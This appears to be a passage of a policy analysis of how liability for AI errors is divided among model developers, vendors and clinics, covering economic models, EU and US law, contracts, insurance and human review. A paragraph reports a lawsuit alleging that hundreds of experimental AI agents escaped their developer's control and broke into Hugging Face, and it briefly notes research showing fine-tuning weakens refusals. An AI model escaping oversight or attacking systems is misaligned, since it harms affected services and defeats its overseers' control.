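Suppose 100 clinics use products built on A's model, and each faces an expected loss of 10 units of money from wrong doses, or 1,000 in total. A can remove the hazard for 200, while each clinic could protect itself for 5, or 500 in total. A should act, because one repair protects every clinic and costs less than their separate precautions. With fewer than 40 clinics, the separate precautions would cost less.

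Now suppose that A's repair removes only 30% of the loss. If A acts alone, the total cost is 200 for the repair plus the remaining loss of 700. The clinics' precautions still work completely:

| Who acts | Total cost if A's repair works fully | Total cost if it removes 30% of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| A alone | 200 | 900 |
| The clinics alone | 500 | 500 |
| A and the clinics | 700 | 700 |

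The clinics should now act. A's repair would have to remove more than 70% of the loss to be the better choice.

Whoever bears the loss will consider only their own costs. If the clinics bear it and A's repair works fully, each clinic will spend 5 to avoid losing 10, and together they will spend 500 on a problem that A could solve for 200. They could each pay A 2 for the repair, but every clinic would prefer the others to pay. Making A bear the whole loss corrects this. In the 30% case, though, it makes the outcome worse. A will spend 200 to save 300, the clinics will have no reason to spend anything, and the total cost will be 900. A could offer a discount to clinics that take precautions, if it can verify that they do.

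*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) reports that economic studies tend to find that developers can prevent harm at the lowest cost. Operators can do less to prevent it as systems become more autonomous, or as the gap between what developers and operators know widens. This is a good reason to begin with A when nobody knows the costs. But in the example, much depends on whether A's repair works in clinics, and A may not be able to tell.

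### When a rule for one company changes another's effort

The calculation treats each company's options as fixed, but A may do less if it knows the law requires C to do more. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) show in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* how a safety rule could make a product less safe in this way.

Their game has a developer, a company that adapts the developer's model, and a regulator, which sets its rules before the companies move. In the simplest version, with A as the developer and C as the adapter, the moves are:

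1. The regulator announces a minimum safety level for A, for C, for both or for neither.
2. A and C agree how to split the revenue. A gets a share δ and C gets the rest.
3. A brings the model's safety from 0 up to a level a.
4. C brings the finished product up to a level s, which can't be lower than a.

Either company can withdraw, in which case neither earns anything. In the paper's worked example, revenue equals s, so customers pay more for a safer product. Each company's cost is the square of the improvement it makes, so the profits are

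A: δs − a²

C: (1 − δ)s − (s − a)².

With no minimum, C earns most by adding (1 − δ)/2 to whatever A has done. A anticipates this and chooses a = δ/2. If they split the revenue equally, each contributes 0.25 and the final safety level is 0.50. Applying the paper's formulas to other rules, with the same equal split, gives:

| Minimum safety level | A's contribution | C's contribution | Final safety | A's profit | C's profit |
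|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| 0.40, for C only | 0 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.200 | 0.040 |
| 0.49, for C only | 0 | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| 0.50, for A only | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.313 |
| 0.50 for A and 1.00 for C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A minimum of 0.40 for C hurts C, even though the product would have reached 0.50 without it. The minimum guarantees A that the product will reach 0.40 even if A does nothing, so A stops working. Revenue falls a little, but A saves the entire cost of its work, and its profit rises. C works harder than before and earns much less, but still takes part because a small profit is better than none.

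With an equal split, a minimum backfires only if it is between 0.375 and 0.50. Below that range, A earns more by contributing as before. Above it, the product has to be safer than it would have been without a rule, unless the minimum is so high that the companies give up. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, every split that gives both companies part of the revenue has some minimum that backfires. The range widens as A's share grows.

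The last row of the table shows that with suitable minimums for both companies, the product is twice as safe and both earn more. They could not reach this outcome through promises alone, because once A had contributed 0.50, C would do better to stop at 0.75 and keep the savings, and A knows this in advance. The rule lets each company rely on the other's contribution.

According to the June 2025 version of Laufer and colleagues' paper, backfiring doesn't occur when only the developer has to meet a minimum, but it can still occur when both companies do if A's minimum is too low compared with C's. The proof for products with both performance and safety assumes that, without regulation, the market would reward some investment in each. If clinics can't tell a safe product from a dangerous one, they may pay nothing extra for safety. A would then have little safety effort to withdraw, so even a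 weak rule for C could only help.

In *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* (Fast Company Middle East), Laufer applies the argument to software that summarises doctors' notes. He draws a comparison with a law that requires restaurants to inspect every ingredient but requires nothing of their suppliers, who might then relax their own checks. He also stresses that the model does not measure the effect of any existing law.

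Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reaches a different answer with a model in which one developer serves several competing companies. The developer invests in safety before it bargains with each company over the price of access. The companies then decide how much safety training to add, and finally how much to sell. More safety data reduces accidents, but with diminishing returns, as in the usual scaling laws of machine learning.

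Tsoy finds that the developer may invest too little because it isn't fully paid for the benefits its work brings to others. Competition generally pushes the downstream companies to invest more than would maximise the industry's profits. In this model, a minimum safety level for either side raises investment, without the backfiring that Laufer and colleagues find. Tsoy attributes the difference to their simpler cost function and to their leaving out competition and the bargaining process. Strict rules can still reduce profits enough to slow adoption or drive the developer out of the market.

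Neither model has been tested against real companies, so the warning about rules for C alone is a possibility to check rather than a forecast. The effect also depends on how much of A's market a rule covers. A sells to customers in every industry, so a rule for clinical software alone would probably have little effect on how carefully it trains its base model. A rule for everyone who builds on foundation models would give it much more reason to take less care. Still, both models suggest that the developer may do too little if the law relies entirely on downstream companies.

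### Developers, deployers or both

The practical case for putting duties on developers is that there are few of them and they have money and expertise. A regulator can supervise a dozen laboratories more easily than every clinic, and a repair to a base model can reach all its users. *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency NTIA, adds that developers have knowledge that others lack but need for their own documentation and disclosures. But A can't test every use of its model. If it had to answer for all of them, it might forbid medical use, including uses that would help patients.

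Others would start with the organisation that deploys the system. NTIA quotes the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, which argued that regulators should focus on operators because operators make the most important decisions about an algorithm's effects on society. E decides which visits the software summarises and whether a doctor compares the dose with the recording. It is also the only company the patient knows. But E may be unable to discover an upstream fault. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also notes that a deployer that checks a system thoroughly pays the whole cost, while the tools and knowledge it produces also help others. Each deployer therefore tends to check too little, especially if it bears only a small part of the harm.

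NTIA concludes that developers and deployers should both be accountable and should share information, with developers explaining intended uses and deployers reporting actual effects. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* would keep the organisation that uses the AI primarily responsible, but would also hold suppliers to account according to their contribution, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) favours joint liability when a system's behaviour changes through use, because the developer and the deployer then have to cooperate on a remedy. In the clinic, this might cover errors that arise when C retrains its model on the doctors' corrections. The paper would place liability first on a deployer that has adapted an open model for its own purpose.

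Sharing a loss can leave every party with too little reason to prevent it. In the example of the 100 clinics and the repair that removes 30% of the loss, if the law makes A bear 60% of any loss and the clinics 40%, the repair would save A 180 but cost it 200. A precaution would save each clinic 4 but cost it 5. Nobody acts, so the total cost is 1,000, which is more than if either side had borne the whole loss. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns against the opposite mistake of letting a party bear none of the loss, since that party will also invest too little in preventing it.

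Dividing the tasks may therefore work better than dividing the losses. A could have a duty to test how reliably its model copies numbers, C to compare every dose with the transcript, and E to report errors to C. A company that skipped its task could then face the whole loss that the omission caused, instead of a fixed percentage. Shares based on relative fault have a similar purpose. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reports that Colorado adopted them in 2026 for certain discrimination claims. They work only if someone can establish who was at fault, whereas a regulator can check before anyone is hurt that C runs its comparison program.

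### Rules for companies that modify models

C is hard to place in any such division. It did not train the base model, but its fine-tuning can weaken A's safeguards. A rule that binds only A could therefore fail even if A complies fully. Williams and colleagues examine whether governments should regulate companies like C directly.

The strongest argument for regulating companies that modify models is that a regulator could then act against the company that created the risk, without waiting for the developer to intervene. Such regulation would also close a loophole. If the law forbade developers to train on certain dangerous data but did not cover modifications, a developer could set up a subsidiary to do the training. Even with a light duty, such as registration, the government would learn who modifies models and how. Careful companies might also welcome clear instructions.

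The main objection is that so many different companies are involved. Williams and colleagues counted over 900,000 models on Hugging Face, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Microsoft's service for OpenAI models, which allows modification, grew from over 1,000 customer organisations to over 18,000 during 2023. Some of these companies are tiny, and compliance costs could drive them out and leave more of the market to large firms. Others might ignore the rules because they expect no one to check. A company that reaches a model only through an API may also lack the access it needs to find or fix a weakness.

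Governments could instead require developers to plan for modifications. A might test how well its safeguards hold up after typical fine-tuning, restrict the data that customers can use, or leave a margin of safety for improvements that others will make. This keeps the number of regulated companies small and extends work that some developers already do. But A can't predict every modification, and it has little control once it publishes its weights. It might also respond by banning modifications or by storing and inspecting its customers' data, which in C's case includes patients' conversations.

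Another option is to add no new duties and rely on voluntary guidance and tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation. Tort law deals only with harm that has occurred, so it is less likely to burden harmless projects. But it develops slowly, and an injured patient may be unable to prove what C's fine-tuning did.

Williams and colleagues recommend guidance for everyone and a legal duty for developers to take likely modifications into account. Governments should watch for harm from modified models and extend the rules to downstream companies only if these measures prove insufficient. Even then, the rules would apply to a company only if the original model was already regulated and the company either knowingly made a significant change to the model's safeguards or had another reason to think the risk might have become unacceptable. The company would have to register, then show that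 the risk was still acceptable or that it had taken effective measures to reduce it.

This seems a sensible way to avoid regulating thousands of harmless projects, and there is still little evidence of actual harm from modifications. The weak point of the approach is the condition about knowledge. C did not intend to change A's safeguards, but the experiments by Cao and colleagues showed that it may have weakened them anyway. C would come under the rules only if it had reason to suspect this, for example because A had warned its customers or C had tested the finished model. A vendor that ran no tests could more easily say that it suspected nothing. The developer's duty should therefore include giving a clear warning, and the vendor's duty should include a basic comparison of the model before and after fine-tuning.

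## How law, contracts and insurance divide the cost of harm

Requiring C to compare the model before and after fine-tuning would not determine who pays if a patient still takes the wrong dose. Regulators can enforce a duty to prevent harm before anyone is hurt, usually with a fine or an order to change the product, while liability arises only after the harm. A company can breach a safety duty without owing anyone compensation, and it may have to compensate a patient even if it followed every rule. EU law largely separates safety duties from liability. The AI Act sets the duties, while the revised Product Liability Directive and national law determine who pays.

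### The AI Act's three roles

In the clinic's chain, the Act's roles would fall roughly like this:

| Role under the Act | Company | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Provider of a general-purpose model | A | Document the model, inform integrators, respect copyright and summarise the training content |
| Provider of an AI system | D, and perhaps C | If the system is high-risk: manage risks, control data quality, keep records, write instructions, and make the system accurate and secure |
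| Deployer | E | If the system is high-risk: follow the instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs and report serious incidents |

C is a system provider if it sells its service as a finished AI system, and otherwise a supplier to D. *Regulating AI Agents* notes that most of the Act's substantive obligations apply only to high-risk systems. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, is high-risk if the device needs an assessment by an outside body. Class IIa software needs this assessment, while software in Class I, the lowest class, generally doesn't.

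In early 2026, Sweden's Medical Products Agency began inspecting "AI scribes", products much like the clinic's. Tandem Health had put its scribe in Class I. According to Tandem Health's *MDR Class I is not enough for an AI medical scribe* (2026), the agency ran simulated consultations through the product and concluded that it belonged in at least Class IIa because later care relies on the notes, even if the doctor has already made the decisions of that visit. The agency also pointed to the company's risk file, which listed a delayed diagnosis due to misinterpreted information. Tandem obtained Class IIa certification in May 2026.

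This finding suggests that D's software would be high-risk too, but it is preliminary, and the summary comes from the inspected company, which admits to a commercial interest. D's software could also fall into a higher class if a wrong output were reasonably likely to cause death or serious deterioration. The agency did not think Tandem's product was likely to cause such harm, but a tenfold overdose of some drugs plausibly would.

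The high-risk duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. D therefore has until August 2028, although medical device law already requires the outside assessment. Its duties under the AI Act could also shrink before then, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lets the Commission limit the Act's requirements for products whose own safety law gives equivalent protection.

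When the duties do apply, D will have to state the system's accuracy, and how D measured it, in the instructions for use. This should be especially useful to E, because a clinic could then compare the stated figure with its own monthly check.

Supervision will be divided in the same way as the supply chain. The Commission's AI Office oversees general-purpose models, and the Omnibus gives it sole authority over most systems made within the same corporate group as the model. A and D are separate companies, so the AI Office would supervise A's model and national authorities would supervise D's product. If an error arises from the combination of the two, no single authority would oversee the whole chain.

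### When a company becomes the provider

A company can take on a provider's duties without building anything from scratch. The current text on the European Commission's *Article 25* page lists three ways in which this happens:

- The company puts its name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system, which remains high-risk.
- It changes the intended purpose of another system so that the system becomes high-risk.

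The third is easy for a small clinic to overlook. If E bought a general office chatbot and set it up to summarise visits for patients' records, E could become the provider of a high-risk system and have to do all the testing and documentation that D would otherwise have done. The first is easier to manage, because the companies can agree by contract that someone else will carry out the duties.

The original provider then loses that role for the system but has to help the new provider. Under the Omnibus, it must supply technical documentation, a warning about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. This duty does not apply if the original provider "has clearly specified" that its system is not to become high-risk. A cautious company can therefore avoid the duty with a sentence in its terms. This protects it from having to help customers it never wanted, but the clinic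 that ignores the sentence gets no help, even though it badly needs the information.

Disclaimers have less effect on whether a system is classified as high-risk. *Regulating AI Agents* describes draft Commission guidelines from May 2026 on systems with many possible uses. To keep such a system out of the high-risk category, a provider would have to exclude high-risk uses consistently in its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone would not be enough if the same materials showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable.

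A separate test determines whether fine-tuning makes C the provider of a new *model*. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says it does not do so automatically. The threshold, discussed in Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), is one third of the computation used to train the original model. Suppose A trained its model on 15 trillion tokens, and C fine-tunes it on 5,000 transcripts of 3,000 tokens each, going through them three times. C's training then covers 45 million tokens. At about the same computation per token, C would need 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, over 100,000 times as many.

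C is far below the computing-power threshold, as is almost every other vendor. But computing power is a poor guide to how much a modification changes a model's safety, since Cao and colleagues weakened models' refusals with 1,600 harmless examples. Any duties C has will come from the system it sells.

### Information the developer must pass on

Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to keep two sets of documents, which the European Commission's *Article 53* page describes. The first is for regulators on request and must include the results of the model's evaluation. The second must give companies that intend to build the model into their systems a good understanding of what it can and cannot do, and enable them to meet their own obligations.

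Article 53 does not expressly require the second set to contain the evaluation results, and it allows developers to protect trade secrets. A could therefore tell C that the model "may make errors in numerical content" without revealing how often. Developers that release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights do not have to provide either set, unless the model poses systemic risk as the Act defines it. The documents go to integrators, so E has no right to them under this article.

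For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with a bank's developers and compliance staff to turn the Act's requirements into a checklist for a hiring tool built on another company's model. The system provider, which builds the tool, is responsible for its final compliance but can't answer some of the checklist's questions without information from the model's developer.

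Article 25 is meant to fill the gap through contracts. The provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the suppliers will give. Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. The AI Office may publish voluntary model contract terms. Having standard terms to cite might help a small vendor more than the right to an agreement alone.

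### Suing over a defective product in the EU

None of these duties requires anyone to compensate the patient. The Commission withdrew its proposal for a separate AI liability directive in 2025, which leaves the revised Product Liability Directive as the main EU-wide route to compensation. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules still apply to earlier products.

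Liability under the directive is strict, so the patient must prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but need not prove that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. It does not cover a job applicant's lost opportunity or a clinic's lost income.

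The revised directive expressly treats software as a product, including software that runs in the cloud. The exception is free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product still answers for the result. The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product, if the component made the product defective. For the clinic's error, the positions would probably be these:

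| Company | Position under the directive | Argument it might make |
|---|---|---|
| D | Maker of the finished product | The software was as safe as anyone could expect |
| C | Maker of a component | D's shortening of the transcript caused the defect |
| A | Maker of a component | The model was sound, and C and D designed an unsafe product around it |
| B | Perhaps the supplier of a related service | It ran the model as agreed |
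| E | Not a manufacturer, so national medical law applies | Its doctors took reasonable care |

A's argument matters because the directive excuses a component maker if the defect comes from the design of the larger product. If C's prompt and D's shortening together produced the 50 milligrams, A has a good defence. If the model added the zero by itself, A's defence is weaker, though A could still argue that every language model sometimes miscopies a number and that C should have added a check.

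The patient doesn't have to resolve this dispute. Companies liable for the same damage are jointly liable, so the patient can recover the full sum from D and leave D to pursue the others. D also can't reduce what it owes the patient by showing that the doctor signed the summary without reading it, because another party's mistake does not lower a manufacturer's liability to the injured person. D may have a claim against E afterwards.

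The rules on evidence address the difficulties of tracing. Once a patient shows that a claim is plausible, a court can order a defendant to disclose relevant evidence, while protecting trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if D refuses, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use. A summary that lists 50 milligrams when the doctor says 5 in the recording could well count as an obvious malfunction.

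Another presumption applies when a case remains excessively difficult to prove because of its technical complexity. The patient then needs to show only that a defect, or its causal role, is likely. Defendants can rebut all of these presumptions. They can also argue that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but this would be hard to maintain about a well-known weakness of language models.

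The presumption about safety rules links the two kinds of law. If D had sold its scribe as Class I without the outside assessment it needed, a patient could use that breach to help prove a defect. Patients will be able to use breaches of the AI Act's high-risk rules in the same way once those rules apply. Until a court decides such a case, it will be uncertain how closely the broken rule must relate to the injury.

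### American lawsuits against vendors, suppliers and developers

The United States has no general federal counterpart to either European law. People who believe AI has harmed them have to fit their claims into older laws, and plaintiffs have brought such claims against companies at several points in the supply chain.

In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant sued a software vendor for discrimination, but not the employers that had rejected him. Derek Mobley filed the suit in 2023 after applying unsuccessfully for over a hundred jobs through Workday's software. Workday replied that it was not his employer. According to the law firm Maynard Nexsen, the court let the case proceed because the complaint adequately alleged that Workday acted as the employers' agent, and the federal employment statutes at issue define "employer" to include agents.

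In May 2025, the court provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants. Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), another law firm, notes that the standard at this stage is lenient and that courts apply a stricter one after the parties have exchanged evidence. The latest ruling, on 22 June 2026, went mostly against Workday. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin held that California's discrimination law can apply to applicants outside the state because Workday allegedly acted from its headquarters there. She also kept a claim that the software screens out disabled people through signs such as gaps in employment, but dismissed one about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds. Workday says that the claims are false and that its tools don't make hiring decisions. No court has yet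 decided whether the tools discriminated.

The agency theory would not help a patient directly, because it depends on how employment statutes define an employer. It matters more widely because a vendor can't necessarily avoid liability by pointing out that its customer makes the final decision.

*Garcia v. Character Technologies* involved a company further up the supply chain. Megan Garcia sued in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to a chatbot on Character.AI, killed himself. She sued both the chatbot company and Google, where its founders had worked. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of the case. The judge allowed product liability claims over the app's design, and a claim that Google was liable as a component maker because it had allegedly helped integrate its technology into the product. Google denied responsibility for the app. The parties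 agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the claims. The ruling shows that a component claim can survive a motion to dismiss, but Google's connection to Character.AI was much closer than A's connection to C, which is an ordinary sale of access.

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general sued two OpenAI entities over the July attack in which about 700 of the company's experimental agents broke into Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* argues that the attack was foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, removed safeguards during testing and missed signs that agents had escaped. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint also states that OpenAI acknowledged losing control of agents more than 80 times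 but publicly disclosed only 27 incidents. OpenAI has said it is strengthening its test environments and monitoring.

The state relies on its unfair competition law and on public nuisance, which covers interference with rights that a community shares. It wants the court to stop the conduct, make the defendants surrender profits and impose a penalty of $2,500 per violation on each defendant. The penalty will depend on how the court counts violations. If it counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. If it counted each of a million misled users separately, each defendant would owe $2.5 billion. The case is weeks old, and no court has ruled on the allegations.

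OpenAI still controlled the agents, so no integrator or deployer could share the blame, and the case will not settle how to divide a loss along a supply chain. A Florida suit from June 2026 is more relevant to products. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* reports ten claims, including two for negligence and two for product liability. If a court accepts that ChatGPT is a product, developers in some states could face a form of strict liability much like the EU's.

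Congress could replace this patchwork, and two Senate bills from 2025 take very different approaches. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court for defective design or failure to warn. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, which covers tools that professionals use, would give developers immunity from many claims if they published their models' specifications and known limits. Doctors and lawyers would remain responsible for how they used the tools. The clinic's patient might sue A under the AI LEAD Act. Under the RISE Act, A could avoid that claim by publishing the required documents, and the patient would have to seek compensation from the doctor. The RISE Act at least rewards disclosure, but a doctor can do little with a model card that describes a component several steps upstream.

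### Firms that put AI in front of the public

Companies that present generated text to the public have had little success blaming the software. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's website chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The British Columbia Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected this, found negligent misrepresentation and ordered the airline to pay about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees. The small-claims decision binds no other court, though many lawyers cite it. A German ruling of June 2026 on Google's AI search summaries took a similar view.

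*Moffatt* did not consider whether the airline could recover the money from whoever built the chatbot. Applied to the clinic, the case means only that E can't answer a patient's claim by blaming the software. E may still have a claim against D.

Bank supervisors apply the same principle before anything goes wrong. In joint guidance from June 2023, the three main US banking agencies told banks that using an outside company does not reduce their responsibility to operate safely and obey the law. Under 2011 guidance on models, banks were already expected to obtain test results from vendors, do their own checks and plan for the loss of a vendor's model. Banks that could not see inside a vendor's product would have to rely more on testing its results. E would ask D for the same documents, but with much less leverage than a large bank.

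The American Medical Association's position is more favourable to the professional. Its 2019 policy on AI in health care would place liability on whoever is best placed to know the risks and prevent the harm. Under the policy, developers of autonomous clinical systems should accept liability for the systems' failures and carry insurance for it. An employer should be liable if it forces doctors to use a system in a way that prevents them from reducing the risk. The association represents doctors, so it has an obvious interest in this division, and its policy does not bind courts. Still, the point about mandates is persuasive, because a doctor whom E requires to use D's software has less control over the result than one who chose it.

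### How contracts move the loss

A patient who never signed the companies' contracts isn't bound by them, and under the EU directive a manufacturer can't use a contract to limit its liability to an injured person. The contracts determine how the companies divide the cost among themselves afterwards. An indemnity is a promise to cover another party's losses from specified claims. A cap sets the most one party can owe the other. A use restriction prohibits certain uses, and a disclaimer states what the supplier does not guarantee.

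Developers' indemnities mostly concern copyright. In their 2025 business terms, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to defend customers against claims that the service or its output infringed someone's intellectual property. Neither made a comparable promise about wrong answers or guaranteed that output was accurate, and both generally capped their liability at what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months. Customers may also have to indemnify the developer, as OpenAI's 2023 business terms required for claims arising from applications that customers had built.

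Use restrictions differ more. Google's 2025 terms for its Gemini API prohibited use in clinical practice and any use that needed a medical device regulator's approval. OpenAI's less strict policy from October 2025 allowed tailored medical advice if a licensed professional was appropriately involved. If C built its scribe on a service with Google's restriction, it would breach the terms from the first summary, particularly if other regulators agree with Sweden's. C could then lose any indemnity and might owe Google compensation.

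To see what caps do, suppose A's model adds a zero and a court awards the patient 1 million. Each company can recover from its direct supplier, but only up to a year's fees: E can recover 60,000 from D, D can recover 200,000 from C, and C can recover 30,000 from B. B has no claim against A. The final losses depend heavily on whom the patient sues:

| Company | Final loss if the patient sues E | Final loss if the patient sues D |
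|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 30,000 | 30,000 |
| C | 30,000 | 170,000 |
| D | 0 | 800,000 |
| E | 940,000 | 0 |

If the patient sues E, the clinic, E recovers 60,000 from D and bears the rest. D passes its 60,000 on to C, which recovers half from B. If the patient sues D as the manufacturer, D can recover only 200,000 from C and bears 800,000 itself. A, which trained the faulty model, pays nothing in either case. The patient could instead sue A as the maker of a component. A would then owe the whole million, and its caps would not protect it against someone who is not its customer.

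This distribution has little to do with who could have prevented the error most cheaply. Fees depend on how much a company sells and damages on how badly a patient was hurt, so a cheap component can lead to large damages. E could ask D for a higher cap for bodily injury, a common request in contracts for other technology. If D agreed to a cap of 1 million, the result would be the same whether the patient sued E or D, and D would have more reason to check doses. D would probably charge more in return, or ask C for a higher cap too. A company with six employees and no insurance would probably be unable to pay 1 million, even if it had agreed to.

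### What insurers exclude and cover

Most businesses that use AI have relied on ordinary insurance policies, which often don't mention AI, so whether they cover an AI error depends on general wording. A doctor's malpractice insurance might pay for a wrong dose because the doctor signed the record, while D's policy for professional errors might pay for a fault in the software, so each insurer has a reason to argue that the other should pay.

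Insurers have begun to exclude AI-related claims. In January 2026, Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies. The broadest removes cover for injury, property damage and certain other claims that arise from generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted an "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover directors' decisions and professional mistakes. These exclusions apply only if an insurer adds them to a policy, so two clinics with similar-looking insurance may have very different protection.

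Insurers have good reason to be cautious about shared models. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 clinics, each with a 1% chance per year of a claim for 1 million, so it expects to pay 10 million a year. If the claims are independent, the chance of more than 20 in a year is below 0.2%, so 20 million would nearly always be enough. If every clinic uses the same model and it causes claims at all of them at once, on average once in a hundred years, the average annual cost is still 10 million, but the insurer must pay 1 billion in the bad year. Real clinics would fall somewhere between these extremes, and insurers have too little experience with AI claims to know where.

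Some companies instead sell insurance designed for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025, the start-up Armilla began offering a policy through insurers at Lloyd's of London. The policy pays for certain losses if a system performs worse than expected, for example when its accuracy falls well below its initial measured level. Another start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, combines insurance with a safety standard and audits.

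Insurers that test a vendor's service before selling it a policy could help discipline vendors, because insurers lose money if they accept careless ones. But the protection depends on which failures the policy covers. If C's service copied 99% of doses correctly when Armilla's assessors tested it and still does a year later, a policy that pays only for a decline in performance would not cover the patient whose dose was in the other 1%. C would need insurance for the injury itself, and E would need to see the policy's exclusions before relying on C's promise to pay.

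## The argument for human review of generated outputs

The main attraction of human review in a long supply chain is that a reviewer can correct an error before anyone acts on it, whichever company caused it. A doctor at clinic E who compared the summary with the recording could change 50 milligrams back to 5, whereas insurance would pay only after a patient had taken the wrong dose.

Human review requires a person to check the output before it takes effect and to have the power to correct or stop it. C's program for comparing doses with the transcript is a useful check, but it is not human review because no person does the checking. The requirement is also not met if a doctor first reads the summary after the pharmacy has dispensed the drug, or if a secretary notices the 50 but cannot change or hold the record.

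### Four practices that share the name

The words "human review" on a risk register show only that somebody was involved, argues Karl Hopkins, in *If your AI risk register says ‘human review', send it back*, an opinion piece by a British public-sector practitioner with a background in operational risk. That person could be doing any of four things:

| Practice | What the doctor does | When it catches the wrong dose |
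|---|---|---|
| Checking against sources | Compares the summary with the recording | If the recording covers the whole visit and the doctor checks the dose |
| Judging plausibility | Reads the summary and considers whether it makes sense | If 50 milligrams looks odd for this drug or patient |
| Approving an action | Presses the button that sends the prescription | If the screen shows the dose and the doctor checks it |
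| Signing for the result | Puts their name to the record | Never by itself |

Checking whether generated text is plausible is a weak test, because models learn to write plausible text. If a model fills a gap in a transcript with a drug's usual dose of 50 milligrams, an experienced doctor will expect to see that dose, so experience may make the error harder to notice.

A Florida appeal, *Clerk of the Ct. v. Rangel* (2025), shows the difference between reading a draft and checking its sources. A lawyer inexperienced in appeals hired a contract paralegal to help with a brief. He read, finalised and filed the draft, which contained invented quotations and citations to nonexistent cases. He could judge whether the argument made sense by reading it, but he had to look up the cases to learn whether they were real.

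The source also has to be independent of the output. In *Arbuckle v Tanner*, which Karl Hopkins describes, AI-generated court transcripts appeared to carry a real transcriber's name, registration number and signature, though she had not produced them. The opposing lawyers obtained a separate transcript, found 39 discrepancies and contacted the transcriber. Rereading the filed version would not have revealed any of this. Similarly, a note on D's screen that a summary "matches the transcript" does not replace checking the recording.

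Approving and signing can involve different people. A nurse might release the prescription at noon, and a doctor might sign thirty summaries at once at the end of the day. The clinic could truthfully describe both as human review, even if neither person had checked a dose against any source.

### Every output, a sample or a later look

Suppose the software writes 1,000 summaries a month for E and ten of them contain a wrong dose. Doctors who review every summary have a chance to stop all ten. If they check a random 50 instead, the sample has only about a 40% chance of including any of the ten.

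Sampling is much better at revealing a change in the service. If a bad update raised the number of wrong doses to 100 a month, the same sample would include about five, with a less than 1% chance of including none. E would then know to stop using the software, although most of that month's errors would already be in patients' records.

After-the-fact monitoring relies on evidence that appears once people have used the outputs, such as pharmacists' queries, complaints and later corrections. It can reveal patterns that no one would notice in a single day, but only after patients have faced the hazard. E's monthly run of recorded visits with known doses, by contrast, is a test, and no patient depends on the summaries it produces.

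### Six premises

The case for reviewing every output rests on six premises:

1. The companies in the chain cannot find every upstream hazard in advance.
2. Many of the hazards they miss show in the output.
3. The deployer can check an output without any supplier's cooperation.
4. A competent reviewer can recognise the error.
5. The reviewer has the time and authority to stop it.
6. A named person then answers for the result.

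The conclusion is that the deployer should have a person review each output before using it.

The first premise has good support. Hosts change models without notice, and some hazards arise only when components from different companies work together. The fourth and fifth premises are claims about how people behave at work, so they need evidence from workplaces.

Premises 2 to 5 describe steps that must all succeed before review stops an error. To use invented figures, suppose 80% of errors show in the output, the clinic has the source for 90% of those, and the doctor recognises 70% of the errors that remain and has the time and authority to stop 90% of the errors recognised. Review would then stop only about 45% of all errors (0.8 × 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.9), even though no single step looks especially weak.

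Premise 6 is different because it can hold even when the reviewer misses the error. Someone who cares mainly about accountability may therefore want a reviewer's signature even if the reviewer rarely catches errors, but the patient has less reason to be satisfied with that.

Even if all six premises are true, review has to be worth the effort. If C's program can compare every dose with the recording more reliably than a tired doctor can, E might do better to let the program check the doses and have the doctor check what the program can't.

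### Hazards that no single output reveals

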